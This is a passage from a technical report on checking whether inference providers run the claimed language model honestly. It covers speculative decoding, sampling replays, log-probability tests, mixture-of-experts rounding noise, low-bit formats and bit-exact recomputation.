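Like prefill, the method saves time because the large model fetches its weights once for several tokens. If the server accepts each draft token with probability 0.8, a round with four draft tokens yields 3.4 tokens on average per pass of the large model. The real gain varies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that the large model's checks take up most of the time, and that the number of accepted tokens differs markedly between requests and between positions in the same reply.

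The replacement step exactly cancels the acceptance rule's bias towards the draft model's choices. Suppose the draft model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the large model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The server accepts A five times in seven, so accepted A's make up 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5 of all outcomes. It always accepts B and C, which contribute 0.2 and 0.1. In the remaining 0.2 of cases, it rejects A and draws a replacement. The difference *q* − *p* is 0.1 for both B and C, so each gets half of these cases. The totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which match the large model's probabilities.

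*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) gives the general proof. A token with *q* ≤ *p* can appear only if it is drafted and accepted, which happens with probability *p* × *q*/*p* = *q*. A token with *q* > *p* is drafted and accepted with probability *p* and chosen as a replacement with probability *q* − *p*, for a total of *q*.

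### Why an honest provider fails the replay

Speculative decoding keeps each token's probability the same, but it can change which token a given seed produces. Suppose the large model would pick token A with that seed in ordinary sampling. If the draft model proposes B instead, and the large model gives B a higher probability than the draft model does, the server always accepts B. A different draft model might have proposed A.

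Daliri and colleagues showed this by asking Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 model whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently. With no draft model, it answered "Yes some NP-hard problems have efficient approximation algorithms." With the same seed and a 9-billion-weight draft model, it answered about getting within a bounded factor of the optimal solution. A 2-billion-weight draft model led to a third wording.

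A verifier that replays ordinary sampling would get roughly the same result from an honest provider that uses speculative decoding as from one that used the wrong seed. In Karvonen and colleagues' main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had an average Token-DiFR score of 0.51 with a wrong seed and 0.04 with 4-bit weights. The verifier would therefore rate the honest provider as far worse than a dishonest one that used heavy quantization, and a few hundred tokens would be enough to accuse the honest provider with confidence.

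Audits at temperature zero avoid this problem. *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) notes that the acceptance rule then becomes a check for equality, so the server keeps a draft token only if it is the large model's top choice. Apart from rounding, the reply is the same as it would be without a draft model. Cross-entropy and activation fingerprints still work, because neither needs the seed.

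### Recording how each token arose

Karvonen and colleagues propose extending Token-DiFR to the standard method. While generating, the provider records whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or a bonus. The verifier runs both the draft model and the large model over the whole text in prefill, which gives it *p* and *q* at every position. It then computes how likely the claimed token was under the recorded mode and the seed, allowing for benign noise in both models.

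The records would be small, since two bits can distinguish three modes. The extra pass takes little compute if the draft model is small. For the Gemma pair, a 2-billion-weight draft model would add about 7% to the verifier's arithmetic and a 9-billion-weight one about a third. But the verifier also needs the draft model's weights, and a provider that trained its own draft model may not want to share them. The provider also has to change its server, which plain Token-DiFR does not require.

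Karvonen and colleagues did not test the extension, so nobody knows its false positive rate or how many tokens it needs. It may be least reliable on replacement tokens. Their probabilities depend on *q* − *p*, and when the two models nearly agree, the difference is mostly rounding error. If *q* is 0.500 and *p* is 0.499, an error of 0.001 in either can double the difference or reduce it to zero. The server rarely rejects a draft when the models agree this closely, so such tokens should be uncommon.

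The extension also needs a defence against false records, because a provider that chooses the labels can give each token whichever one makes it look most plausible. The verifier could prevent this by also replaying the acceptance decision, since the seed fixes the random number used in it. If the draft model proposes A in the earlier example and the random number is 0.6, the server must accept A because 0.6 is below 5/7. Labelling A as a replacement would then contradict the provider's own seed.

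### Scores for other samplers

The Token-DiFR score is a gap between two noisy logits, so it applies only to Gumbel-Max sampling. For procedures with no convenient formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest simulation. The verifier adds small random errors to its own logits, runs the provider's sampling procedure with the claimed seed, and repeats this, for instance 1,000 times. The score is

ln( share of trials that produce the claimed token + ε ),

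where the small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

In the earlier Token-DiFR example, three tokens had noisy logits of 2.1, 2.2 and 0.3. If the simulated errors have a spread of 0.05, the second token ranks highest in about 921 of 1,000 trials, the first in about 79 and the third in none. A provider that claims the first token therefore gets a score of about −2.5. To save time, Karvonen and colleagues add simulated errors to only the 100 highest logits. They found that simulation often performs nearly as well as an exact formula, although 1,000 trials cannot distinguish a token with a chance of one in 10,000 from an impossible one.

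Some software, including Hugging Face's, uses inverse-transform sampling, which does have a formula. The sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number *u*, and picks the token whose interval contains it. With probabilities of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, the intervals end at 0.49, 0.89 and 1. If *u* is 0.48, the sampler picks the first token.

A tiny rounding difference could have moved the boundary at 0.49 below 0.48, so the verifier should not rule out the second token. Karvonen and colleagues treat *u* as if it had a bell-shaped error with spread σ, and score the claimed token *g* by the share of the bell that falls in its interval:

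ln[ Φ((*C*_g − *u*)/σ) − Φ((*C*_{g−1} − *u*)/σ) + ε ],

where *C*_{g−1} and *C*_g are the ends of the interval and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, the first token gets 84% of the bell, the second 16% and the third practically nothing.

### What other techniques would require

Karvonen and colleagues designed their extension for one algorithm, but vLLM's user guide, *Speculative Decoding*, lists several other ways to produce drafts. Each changes what the verifier needs to replay the drafts.

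| Technique | Source of the drafts | What a replay needs besides the large model and the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draft model | A smaller language model | The draft model's weights and each token's mode |
| EAGLE, multi-token prediction | A small network attached to the large model | That network's weights, each token's mode and the start of each round |
| N-gram lookup | Repeated phrases in the text so far | The lookup settings and each token's mode |
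| Suffix decoding | Phrases in this request and earlier ones | A record of the drafts, or the stored requests as they stood at the time |
| Several drafts at once | One or more draft models | All the drafts and their probabilities |
| Relaxed acceptance | Any of these | The exact acceptance rule |
| Format constraints | None needed | The required format and the order of the filters |

Suffix decoding is the hardest of these methods to audit. By default, vLLM can draw on up to 10,000 earlier requests when it drafts tokens, so the token one customer receives may depend on what other customers have typed. A verifier could not reconstruct those drafts without seeing other customers' conversations. The provider would have to either record the drafts or use vLLM's option to turn off the shared store of earlier requests.

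Relaxed acceptance keeps some drafts that the standard rule would reject, so the text no longer follows the large model's probabilities. Modular's serving software offers four acceptance rules, including one called "typical-acceptance". *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that relaxed rules make models perform worse, particularly on security-critical tasks. If a provider uses one without disclosing it, a failed replay correctly signals a change in how tokens were chosen.

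Output constraints affect the replay even without a draft model. A customer may require a reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the server then blocks every token that would break the format. Suppose the reply must begin with an opening brace, but the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and the brace 0.1%. A verifier that replays the reply without this constraint would give the brace a very high score or find that the top-p filter excludes it.

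A verifier may need to know the order of operations as well as the format. The vLLM code blocks forbidden tokens before it applies top-k and top-p, so the brace is the only candidate left and gets a score of 0. A verifier that applied top-p first would already have removed the brace. vLLM can also penalise repeated words, ban particular words and limit how long a model reasons, and a provider may set some of these options without telling the customer. Karvonen and colleagues did not evaluate constrained decoding.

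### LOGIC: comparing probabilities

A verifier can avoid all these complications by checking the large model's probabilities and ignoring how the server used them. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes such a method for Inference.net, a network of up to 10,000 GPUs that anyone can join. For each generated token, the provider returns the 20 highest log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities), rounded to the nearest 0.001. Most serving software can already report log-probabilities. After compression, the 20 values take 25 to 31 bytes per token, more than three times as much as a TOPLOC fingerprint.

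The verifier picks 10 random positions in the reply, recomputes the top 20 there, and keeps the tokens that appear in both lists. It pools the provider's values for these tokens in one set and its own in another. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *x* of | *F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*) |,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of the provider's values at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) is the same for the verifier's. LOGIC converts *D* into a p-value and accepts the provider if this is at least 0.95.

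Singh tested LOGIC with 10,000 prompts on Llama 3.2 3B. Honest runs on an H100 or a consumer 4090 scored above 0.999. An 8-bit version scored about 0.15 and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B about 0.006, so the method distinguished both from the honest runs. But this test used the top 10 values and apparently 40 positions per reply, while the advertised overhead is for the top 20 values and 10 positions.

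The 0.95 limit on the p-value is tuned, much like TOPLOC's, and does not imply a 5% false alarm rate. Two independent samples from the same distribution would give a p-value below 0.95 about 95% of the time. Honest providers still pass because their numbers are nearly identical to the verifier's.

Pooling also discards which token each probability belongs to. If the provider's model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, and the correct model gives "cat" 30% and "dog" 60%, the two pools are identical. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching values, which would reveal the swap.

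Checking only 10 positions saves less work than it seems to. Singh counts only the 10 single-token computations, which took 0.98 seconds with stored attention values. The verifier must first process all the text before each position to get those values. A full prefill pass does the same processing and also yields the probabilities at every position.

Singh's main claim is that LOGIC catches a provider that processes the prompt with the correct model and then generates with a cheaper one. Singh calls this a "speculative decoding attack", though it is unrelated to honest speculative decoding. TOPLOC fingerprints both the prompt and every 32 generated tokens, so Singh is wrong to argue that it checks only the prompt and therefore misses this attack.

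Karvonen and colleagues object that LOGIC, like TOPLOC, does not show which model wrote the text. It therefore misses a provider who generates text with a cheaper model, then runs the correct model over the finished text and reports the correct model's log-probabilities. It does catch a provider who reports the cheaper model's log-probabilities. Honest speculative decoding passes the check because vLLM reports the large model's log-probabilities whichever model proposed the token.

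### A standard sampler that ignores the draft

To check the choice of token as well, the verifier must be able to reproduce the sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues suggest making vLLM's procedure the standard for open-weight models, or having providers offer it as an optional mode alongside their own. They argue that this would slow servers very little, because sampling rarely limits their speed. But as with audits at temperature zero, a dishonest provider could behave honestly in the optional mode and cheat the rest of the time.

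A standard based on vLLM would have to name the exact version of the code as well as the settings, because vLLM's sampling code changes. In April 2026, *Avoid eager recovery sampling in speculative rejection* (masterFoad, 2026) proposed drawing replacement tokens with a form of inverse-transform sampling, which would keep the probabilities the same but produce different tokens from a given seed. That month, bedeks (2026) proposed a fix for a setting that was supposed to use the draft model's probabilities in the acceptance rule. An older part of vLLM had dropped those probabilities and used another rule without warning, so a provider could have reported its settings honestly and still failed a replay.

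Speculative decoding could instead use a rule that keeps the draft from affecting the output. In Daliri and colleagues' version, both models add the same Gumbel noise to their own logits and pick the token with the highest total. The server always emits the large model's pick, and the draft saves time whenever the two picks agree. Apart from rounding, the text is the same as ordinary Gumbel-Max sampling would give with the same seed. A verifier could then use plain Token-DiFR without the draft model's weights or any record of modes.

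This rule accepts somewhat fewer drafts. Let *D* now be half the sum of the differences |*p*ᵥ − *q*ᵥ|. The standard rule accepts a draft with probability 1 − *D*, and the shared-noise rule with probability at least (1 − *D*)/(1 + *D*). In the example with A, B and C, *D* is 0.2, so the standard rule accepts 80% of drafts and the shared-noise rule at least 67%. The exact formula in Daliri and colleagues' paper gives 79.4% for the shared-noise rule in this example. In their measurements with the 27- and 2-billion-weight Gemma models, the acceptance rate was also often close to the best possible. The large model's answer about NP-hard problems stayed the same with both draft models.

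*List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the idea to several drafts at once. *On the SPOT* (2026) proves the same property for diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. For a replay to work, the noise must depend only on the seed and the token's position. If the server instead takes random numbers from a running sequence, each rejected draft uses some up, and the verifier can't tell which numbers the server used for later tokens.

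Current software offers only part of what a verifier needs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a guide for another widely used serving program, says that a seed takes effect under speculative decoding only in deterministic mode. That mode slowed generation by an average of 34% when SGLang introduced it in 2025, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), so a provider using it would lose part of the speed gained from drafting. The guide says that runs with the same seed give the same response, but not that this response matches the one the large model would have given without drafts.

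vLLM tests that speculative decoding preserves the large model's probabilities and, at temperature zero, its tokens. Its guide makes no such promise for seeded requests at higher temperatures, and its sampling code returns tokens and log-probabilities without saying which tokens were drafts, replacements or bonuses. A provider that wanted to support Karvonen and colleagues' extension would have to add that record itself.

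## New architectures, number formats and hardware

Even when a provider and a verifier use the same sampling procedure, their logits differ slightly, by an amount that depends on the model. In the DiFR tests, changing the equipment hardly affected the scores of the two dense models, which use all their weights for every token. But on some equipment, honest runs of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored as badly as runs with a real deviation. Cankaya notes that most frontier models are also mixture-of-experts models.

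### How rounding can change the experts

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router gives every expert a score *s* for the current token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs with weights

*g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

where the sum covers the selected experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and selects eight.

*Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 on one system and to experts 2 and 8 on another. Suppose (with invented scores) that expert 2 scores 2.00, expert 7 scores 1.01 and expert 8 scores 1.00. The first system selects experts 2 and 7, with weights of 73% and 27%. On the second system, rounding swaps the scores of experts 7 and 8. The two scores change by 0.01, but 27% of the layer's output now comes from a different expert. The next layer's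 router therefore receives a noticeably different input and may select different experts too. When the router selects eight experts per token, the lowest-scoring one usually has a smaller weight, so a single swap matters less.

Such swaps are common when two programs run the same model. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured them in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model answered 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then processed the same text in Megatron, a training program. About 10% of routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

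Ma's team also compared the probabilities that SGLang and Megatron gave to each token. The divergence, on a standard measure, was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. When the team made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had selected, the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.00075. Routing therefore caused almost 90% of the excess over the dense model. *Relax* (2026), a report on another training system, found that the same remedy reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

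The order in which a layer adds up its experts' outputs can change what a model writes. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which selects six experts per token, giving 720 possible orders. Zhu froze the calculation at one layer, tried every order and let the model continue at temperature zero. Swapping the first two terms makes no difference, so there were 360 distinct cases. After a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday", the model wrote about layoffs in 202 cases, hiring in 113 and something else in 45.

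Zhu used coarser rounding than the model's own for this test. When the rounding matched the model's, the order made no difference in the cases tried, so the experiment doesn't show how often real servers have this problem. Zhu also found that two runs with different stored attention values can produce the same tokens for a while and diverge later. Feeding the provider's tokens to the verifier therefore doesn't remove earlier numerical differences.

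### Pooling honest runs from different equipment

The table gives measurements by Karvonen and colleagues for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with one H200 running vLLM as the verifier. A gap is the Token-DiFR score before the cap. The last column counts tokens that fail the verifier's top-k or top-p filter, and the gap figures exclude these tokens.

| Provider | Matching tokens | Average gap | Gap exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | Tokens failing the filter |
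|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | | | | |
| One H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.11% |
| Four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.12% |
| One A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| One H200, Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 | 0.24% |
| **Deviating, on one H200** | | | | |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.40% |
| Random choice from the top 2 on 1% of tokens | 99% | 0.00 | 1.86 | 0.31% |
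| fp8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

The main analysis pooled the four honest set-ups that used vLLM. With this baseline, Token-DiFR missed the two smallest deviations. For a temperature of 1.1, its AUC at 1% FPR was still 0.4975 with 10,000 tokens, so it detected essentially nothing. When it averaged the scores in the usual way, it also missed the sampling bug that picked from the top two tokens.

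Batches larger than 10,000 tokens would not have helped detect the changed temperature. The full AUC rose from 0.62 with 1,000 tokens to 0.77 with 10,000. That is close to 0.75, the value that results when a deviating provider scores worse than three of four honest set-ups and better than the fourth. The fourth is presumably the single A100, which has much larger gaps than the others. If its honest average is higher than the deviating provider's, a larger batch would only make that difference clearer.

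When the provider and verifier both used the reference H200 set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest deviations. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched on 99.9% of tokens in this set-up, compared with 99% for the dense models. Cankaya also got bit-identical log-probabilities from repeated vLLM runs of this model on texts of about 120,000 tokens. The noise therefore appears when the provider and verifier calculate differently, and is not inherent to mixture-of-experts models.

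Karvonen's team could not tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the serving software was mainly responsible. The experiment by Ma and colleagues points to routing, although it compared different programs. The type of chip can't be the whole explanation, because four A100s and four H200s gave almost the same scores and only the single A100 stood out. The scores were close even though the two chips' generations, Ampere and Hopper, use different arithmetic in their matrix units, according to research cited in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). vLLM may have used a different routine for some step on the single A100, but the DiFR paper doesn't identify one.

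### Scores that count only rare, large gaps

Different pooling of the same token scores can recover some of the lost detection. Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing each score *s* with

min(*s*, *q*₉₉.₉₉₉) if *s* ≥ *q*₉₉.₉₉, and 0 otherwise,

where the two *q*'s are the 99.99th and 99.999th percentiles of honest scores. They then averaged as before. This discards nearly all of the ordinary noise and keeps only the most extreme tokens. For the bug that picked from the top two, the AUC at 1% FPR rose to 1.0 with 10,000 tokens.

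The last column of the table suggests why. Tokens that fail the filter have an infinite gap, so they always count. The bug often picks the second-best token when the model is almost certain of the best one, and top-p would have excluded that token. About 31 tokens in 10,000 fail the filter with the bug, compared with at most 12 for an honest vLLM set-up.

Karvonen's team reports this pooling only for the sampling bugs, but it should also work for the temperature. A higher temperature lets more tokens through the provider's top-p filter, and about 40 in 10,000 tokens then fail the verifier's filter. If the verifier raised an alarm at 22 such tokens, and failures were independent, the alarm would go off less than 1% of the time for the noisiest honest vLLM set-up, about 96% of the time for the bug and over 99% of the time for the temperature change. These figures are calculated from the table,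 not measured, and the test would be less reliable if failures clustered in particular replies.

Cross-entropy also detects both deviations in the pooled setting. Its average was 0.27 for all five honest set-ups, including Hugging Face's, and 0.29 at a temperature of 1.1. The set-up affects which token a seed produces, but barely affects how surprising the tokens are on average. Cross-entropy is therefore a useful second check when the verifier can't match the provider's hardware, as long as the provider isn't tuning its temperature to defeat it.

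### Fingerprints from a different chip

Activation fingerprints also have to be larger when the chips differ. The table gives the fewest bytes per token at which each scheme detected an fp8 KV cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a false positive rate below 1%. The verifier always used an H200.

| AUC target | Activation-DiFR, H200 provider | Activation-DiFR, A100 provider | TOPLOC, A100 provider |
|---|---|---|---|
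| 0.95 | 0.156 | 1.438 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.281 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 30 | 54 |

To reach an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needs 0.281 bytes per token when the provider and verifier use the same chip and 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when their chips differ. The fingerprint is then larger than the English text it covers. TOPLOC needs 32 bytes per token when the chips differ, so Activation-DiFR's random projection saves about 77%, compared with about half on matched chips.

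The noise might be reduced more directly if the provider listed the experts it used for each token and the verifier used the same ones, as Ma's team did in training. *Miles v0.1* explains that SGLang can already return this list with the generated tokens. But Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight experts in each of 48 layers, so at one byte per expert the list would take 384 bytes per token, 48 times as much as a TOPLOC fingerprint takes.

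The verifier would also have to check the provider's list of experts, because a dishonest provider could name whichever experts made its numbers fit. The verifier could accept an unexpected expert only if its own router scored that expert very close to the cutoff. Both this rule and the use of recorded routes for verification are extrapolations, because Ma and colleagues tested recorded routes only for keeping training stable.

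### Which differences to tolerate

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These runs used the right weights, number format and sampling rule, but their gaps were about as large as those from an fp8 KV cache, which the team considered too large to accept as benign noise. When these runs were included, the fp8 cache became hard to detect, but 4-bit weights and a wrong seed did not.

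This choice affects the reported results. In the table, the Hugging Face gaps are larger than even those from 4-bit weights. The single A100 stayed in the pool, although it had the same average gap as the fp8 cache. Leaving it out would probably have made the temperature change detectable, but it would also have meant rejecting honest providers with that set-up.

The DiFR paper leaves the user to decide which differences are acceptable, but they are not always harmless. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes earlier work in which a model's accuracy on the 30 problems of a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. A customer might reasonably want to know about such a difference even if nobody cheated.

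A narrow tolerance wrongly flags honest providers. A verifier that calibrated only on a single H200 would expect about one mismatch in 1,000 tokens, but an honest provider with a single A100 would produce about 30 mismatches in the same number. Separate limits for each set-up would avoid this, but a provider could claim to use the noisiest set-up. For example, a provider that ran an fp8 cache on an H200 could pass by claiming to use a single A100, which would have a looser limit. The verifier would need independent evidence of the hardware.

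Another approach is to stop errors from building up before the comparison. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a proof system for closed models that recomputes randomly chosen steps of the calculation, each from the provider's own recorded inputs. A rounding difference in one layer then can't change which experts the next layer uses, so the error limits can be close to the rounding error of a single step.

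Even these limits depend on software settings. A default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lets some long sums use less precise intermediate results. With this setting, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows from two kinds of matrix product in a small Qwen model exceeded Song's limits, by factors of up to 31. Song estimates that the limits would have to be 5 to 40 times looser to accommodate this setting. In a simulation, 8-bit versions of the same model typically exceeded the original limits by factors of 55 to 438. Limits 40 times looser would still catch the typical 8-bit case, but only narrowly at the lower end of that range.

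Any tolerance that accepts an honest provider's rounding errors also accepts skipped work with an equally small effect. In attention, the model gives each earlier token a weight, and many of these weights are tiny. Song tested how many of the least important tokens a provider could ignore without moving the result by more than half the permitted error. In Qwen3-4B, this saved 12 to 15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 52 to 55% for texts of about 33,000. Recording one more number per token for each part of the attention calculation reduced the saving on the longer texts to 33 to 37%. These figures are upper limits, because the test used advance knowledge of which tokens mattered, and a real provider would have to guess.

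### Models released in 8 or 4 bits

Some developers now release models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, and the reference run for these models has to follow the format's scaling and rounding rules too. Ong and colleagues set TOPLOC's limits only for bf16 and fp32, so a verifier can't assume they suit a model that calculates in fewer bits.

Coarse formats can amplify small differences much as a router does. In MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, groups of 32 numbers share a scale, and each number can take only a few values. The largest are 3, 4 and 6 times the scale. If the software also rounds activations to this format, then with a scale of 1, 4.99 becomes 4 and 5.01 becomes 6, so a difference of 0.02 between two honest runs grows to 2. Few activations lie this close to a boundary, but a model computes thousands in every layer.

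*CertiSum* (2026), a project on reproducible training, measured how often this changes the text. It put 32 questions to Qwen3-8B, generated 64 tokens for each at temperature zero, and compared the replies with those from a single GPU handling one question at a time.

| Calculation | Unchanged in a batch of four on one GPU | Unchanged in a batch of four on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| bf16, with repeatable routines | 29 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
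| Ordinary MXFP4 | 31 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| MXFP4 with CertiSum's fixed sums | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

These figures count whole texts, and a single changed token makes a text count as different. If every token has the same chance of changing, that chance is about 0.4% when 25 of 32 texts are unchanged, and at least 3.7%, with 95% confidence, when all 32 change. In the DiFR tests, an fp8 KV cache changed about 3 to 4% of tokens. A verifier using one GPU could therefore mistake an honest 4-bit provider using four GPUs for one that had compressed its cache. This is a rough inference from one small test on AMD chips that did not use Token-DiFR.

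The results on one GPU are more encouraging, since almost all the 4-bit texts stayed the same when the number of GPUs matched. Checking individual steps may also help. Song's limits produced no false rejections across 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert calculations on five models, some of them in fp8 or MXFP4. This doesn't show that fingerprints of the last hidden state would work as well on such models, because those fingerprints include the errors from every layer.

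### Linear attention, sparse attention and diffusion

Ordinary attention stores values for every earlier token. Linear attention and state-space layers instead compress the past into a running state of fixed size. In a simplified form, the state after token *t* is

*S*ₜ = *a*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *U*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ controls how much of the old state remains and *U*ₜ is the new information. In decode, the provider updates this state one token at a time. In prefill, the verifier processes a whole chunk of tokens together. The two calculations agree in exact arithmetic, but they round at different points, and a difference in *S* carries over to later tokens until *a* shrinks it. Song lists reliable rounding limits for this step as an open problem.

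*Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026) compared the two ways of processing text on small Greek–English models with up to 759 million weights. Some models used only ordinary attention, and others combined it with linear attention and experts. With the original software, all five models in the first round failed a check that their logits agreed within a set tolerance. Three of the five used only ordinary attention, so linear attention was not the sole cause.

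Software that kept the order of addition the same made the logits agree exactly in the final tests. A sixth model, with a newer kind of linear attention, passed the artificial tests but failed twice late in a real Greek document, so a verifier that had tested only short or artificial text would have missed the problem. This model also needed a correction to a different operation.

The corrected software's most likely next token also differed from the original's at 1.4 to 2.8% of positions. If the verifier ran one version and an honest provider ran the other, a temperature-zero audit would show mismatches at that rate, which is not far below the 3% that an fp8 cache causes in the dense DiFR models. The rate may be lower for larger and better-trained models, which may have fewer near-ties.

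Some sparse-attention models attend to only a limited number of earlier tokens. If they select the highest-scoring ones, a near-tie at the cutoff could change the selection, as with a near-tie between experts. This is an inference from the method, and the size of the effect would have to be measured on each model. The reference run would also have to apply the same selection rule, because attending to all the earlier tokens is a different calculation.

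Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and fill in tokens over several passes, often out of order. The finished text doesn't show the model's input at each pass, so a single prefill pass can't reconstruct the earlier steps. In principle, the provider could record which tokens it filled in at each pass, and the verifier could rerun a random sample of passes. This too is an inference from how the models work. The verifier would need to measure separately how much honest runs of these models differ, and the compute required would depend on the number of passes.

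### What to redo for a new model family

A change of architecture or format affects most parts of the check.

| Part of the check | What the verifier has to redo |
|---|---|
| Reference code | Reproduce the new layers, routing rule, running state and rounding, and confirm that prefill agrees with decode on long, real texts |
| Limits | Set them again from honest runs. TOPLOC's limits come from three dense models |
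| Fingerprinted activations | Choose which activations to record and test which of them stay stable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes 16,384 numbers per token between layers, in place of a single ordinary hidden state |
| Calibration runs | Repeat them for each type of chip, number of chips and serving program that the verifier intends to accept |
| Examples of deviations | Add those that the new design makes possible, such as using fewer experts or reading fewer earlier tokens |

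Calibration text is cheap. Karvonen's team used about 2.5 million tokens from the four vLLM set-ups for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would cost perhaps ten dollars at typical prices. Getting access to every kind of hardware and writing a correct reference program take far more effort. The verifier may also have to repeat part of this work after a software update, even if the model stays the same.

A verifier with limited time should start with a set-up that matches the provider's, then add other honest set-ups one at a time. After each addition, it can rerun the test on a known deviation, such as an fp8 cache. If the test no longer detects the deviation, the verifier should give the new set-up its own limits instead of pooling it with the others.

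## Exact recomputation and its use between rival states

TOPLOC and DiFR both rely on a tolerance for numerical differences between honest runs. In June 2026, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that a verifier can usually do without one. His paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of the apparent randomness in inference is reproducible, provided that the provider records a few facts about each run. He has in mind an agreement between rival states, in which one side could falsely blame a mismatch on rounding error. The paper won a best-paper award at an ICML 2026 workshop.

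### Additions in a varying order and in a fixed one

Some GPU programs use atomic additions, in which many groups of threads each compute part of a sum and add it to a shared total as soon as they finish. The hardware guarantees that every part gets added, but the order depends on memory delays, clock speed and chip temperature. The same program can therefore return a different result each time it runs on the same chip with the same input, and a verifier couldn't reproduce that result from the provider's records.

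Nearly all the other sums in inference follow a fixed order. The chip's circuits determine that order at the lowest level. The matrix units of an A100, for example, add eight bf16 products at a time to a running total, and one instruction does this twice. Above that level, software cuts the matrices into tiles and decides how to combine them based on the number format, the library version and the shapes of the matrices. Batch size matters because it changes those shapes, as Horace He had explained.

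Exponentials and square roots also differ between set-ups, because Nvidia's chips approximate them with built-in tables that vary from one chip design to another. Different versions of a mathematics library can round sines and cosines differently. On any one set-up, though, these functions give the same answer every time. The results look random to a customer, who can't see the batch size or the software version, but someone who knows all the conditions can repeat the calculation exactly.

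### Tests on unmodified software

Cankaya tested this on rented Nvidia GPUs with ordinary vLLM and Hugging Face software, without turning on any repeatability settings. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. When he compared decoding runs, he fed the same tokens into each.

Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across chips stayed the same. The vLLM tests compared log-probabilities because vLLM's public interface doesn't expose the activations. The tests with Hugging Face software also compared internal values. Two A100s from different cloud companies, built for different kinds of server, gave identical results.

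In a test with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, an H200 and two versions of the H100 all produced the same hidden states, so a verifier with one of them could check a provider that uses another. The A100, A40 and L40S each differed from the H100 and from one another. The A100 and A40 both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, although Cankaya says that every difference in this test crosses a boundary between chip architectures. A verifier should therefore test a pair of chips before assuming that they match.

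Only one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave results that varied from run to run. Cankaya traced this to its integer dequantization, the step that converts weights stored as 4-bit integers back into floating-point numbers. He isolated the cause on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using a 4-bit format called GPTQ. Qwen3-8B's results were repeatable when vLLM used a routine called Marlin and varied when it fell back on another called exllama, whose source code contains atomic additions.

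Updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, from version 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 changed nothing in any of the 29 layers sampled. But the Qwen model's hidden states differed by 1 to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1, and the differences built up from layer to layer. Nvidia had changed how its library selects matrix routines. An honest operator's software update can therefore shift the activations about as far as TOPLOC's limits allow.

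Changing the batch size usually changed the results also, but changing the text of the other requests in the batch never did. In prefill, batch size had no effect on sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, though less often as the text grew longer.

### What the provider has to record

From these tests, Cankaya draws up a list of five things that a provider must record:

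1. the exact type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format in which the provider serves them
3. how the provider divides the model among chips, separately for prefill and decode
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
5. the batch size in every forward pass.

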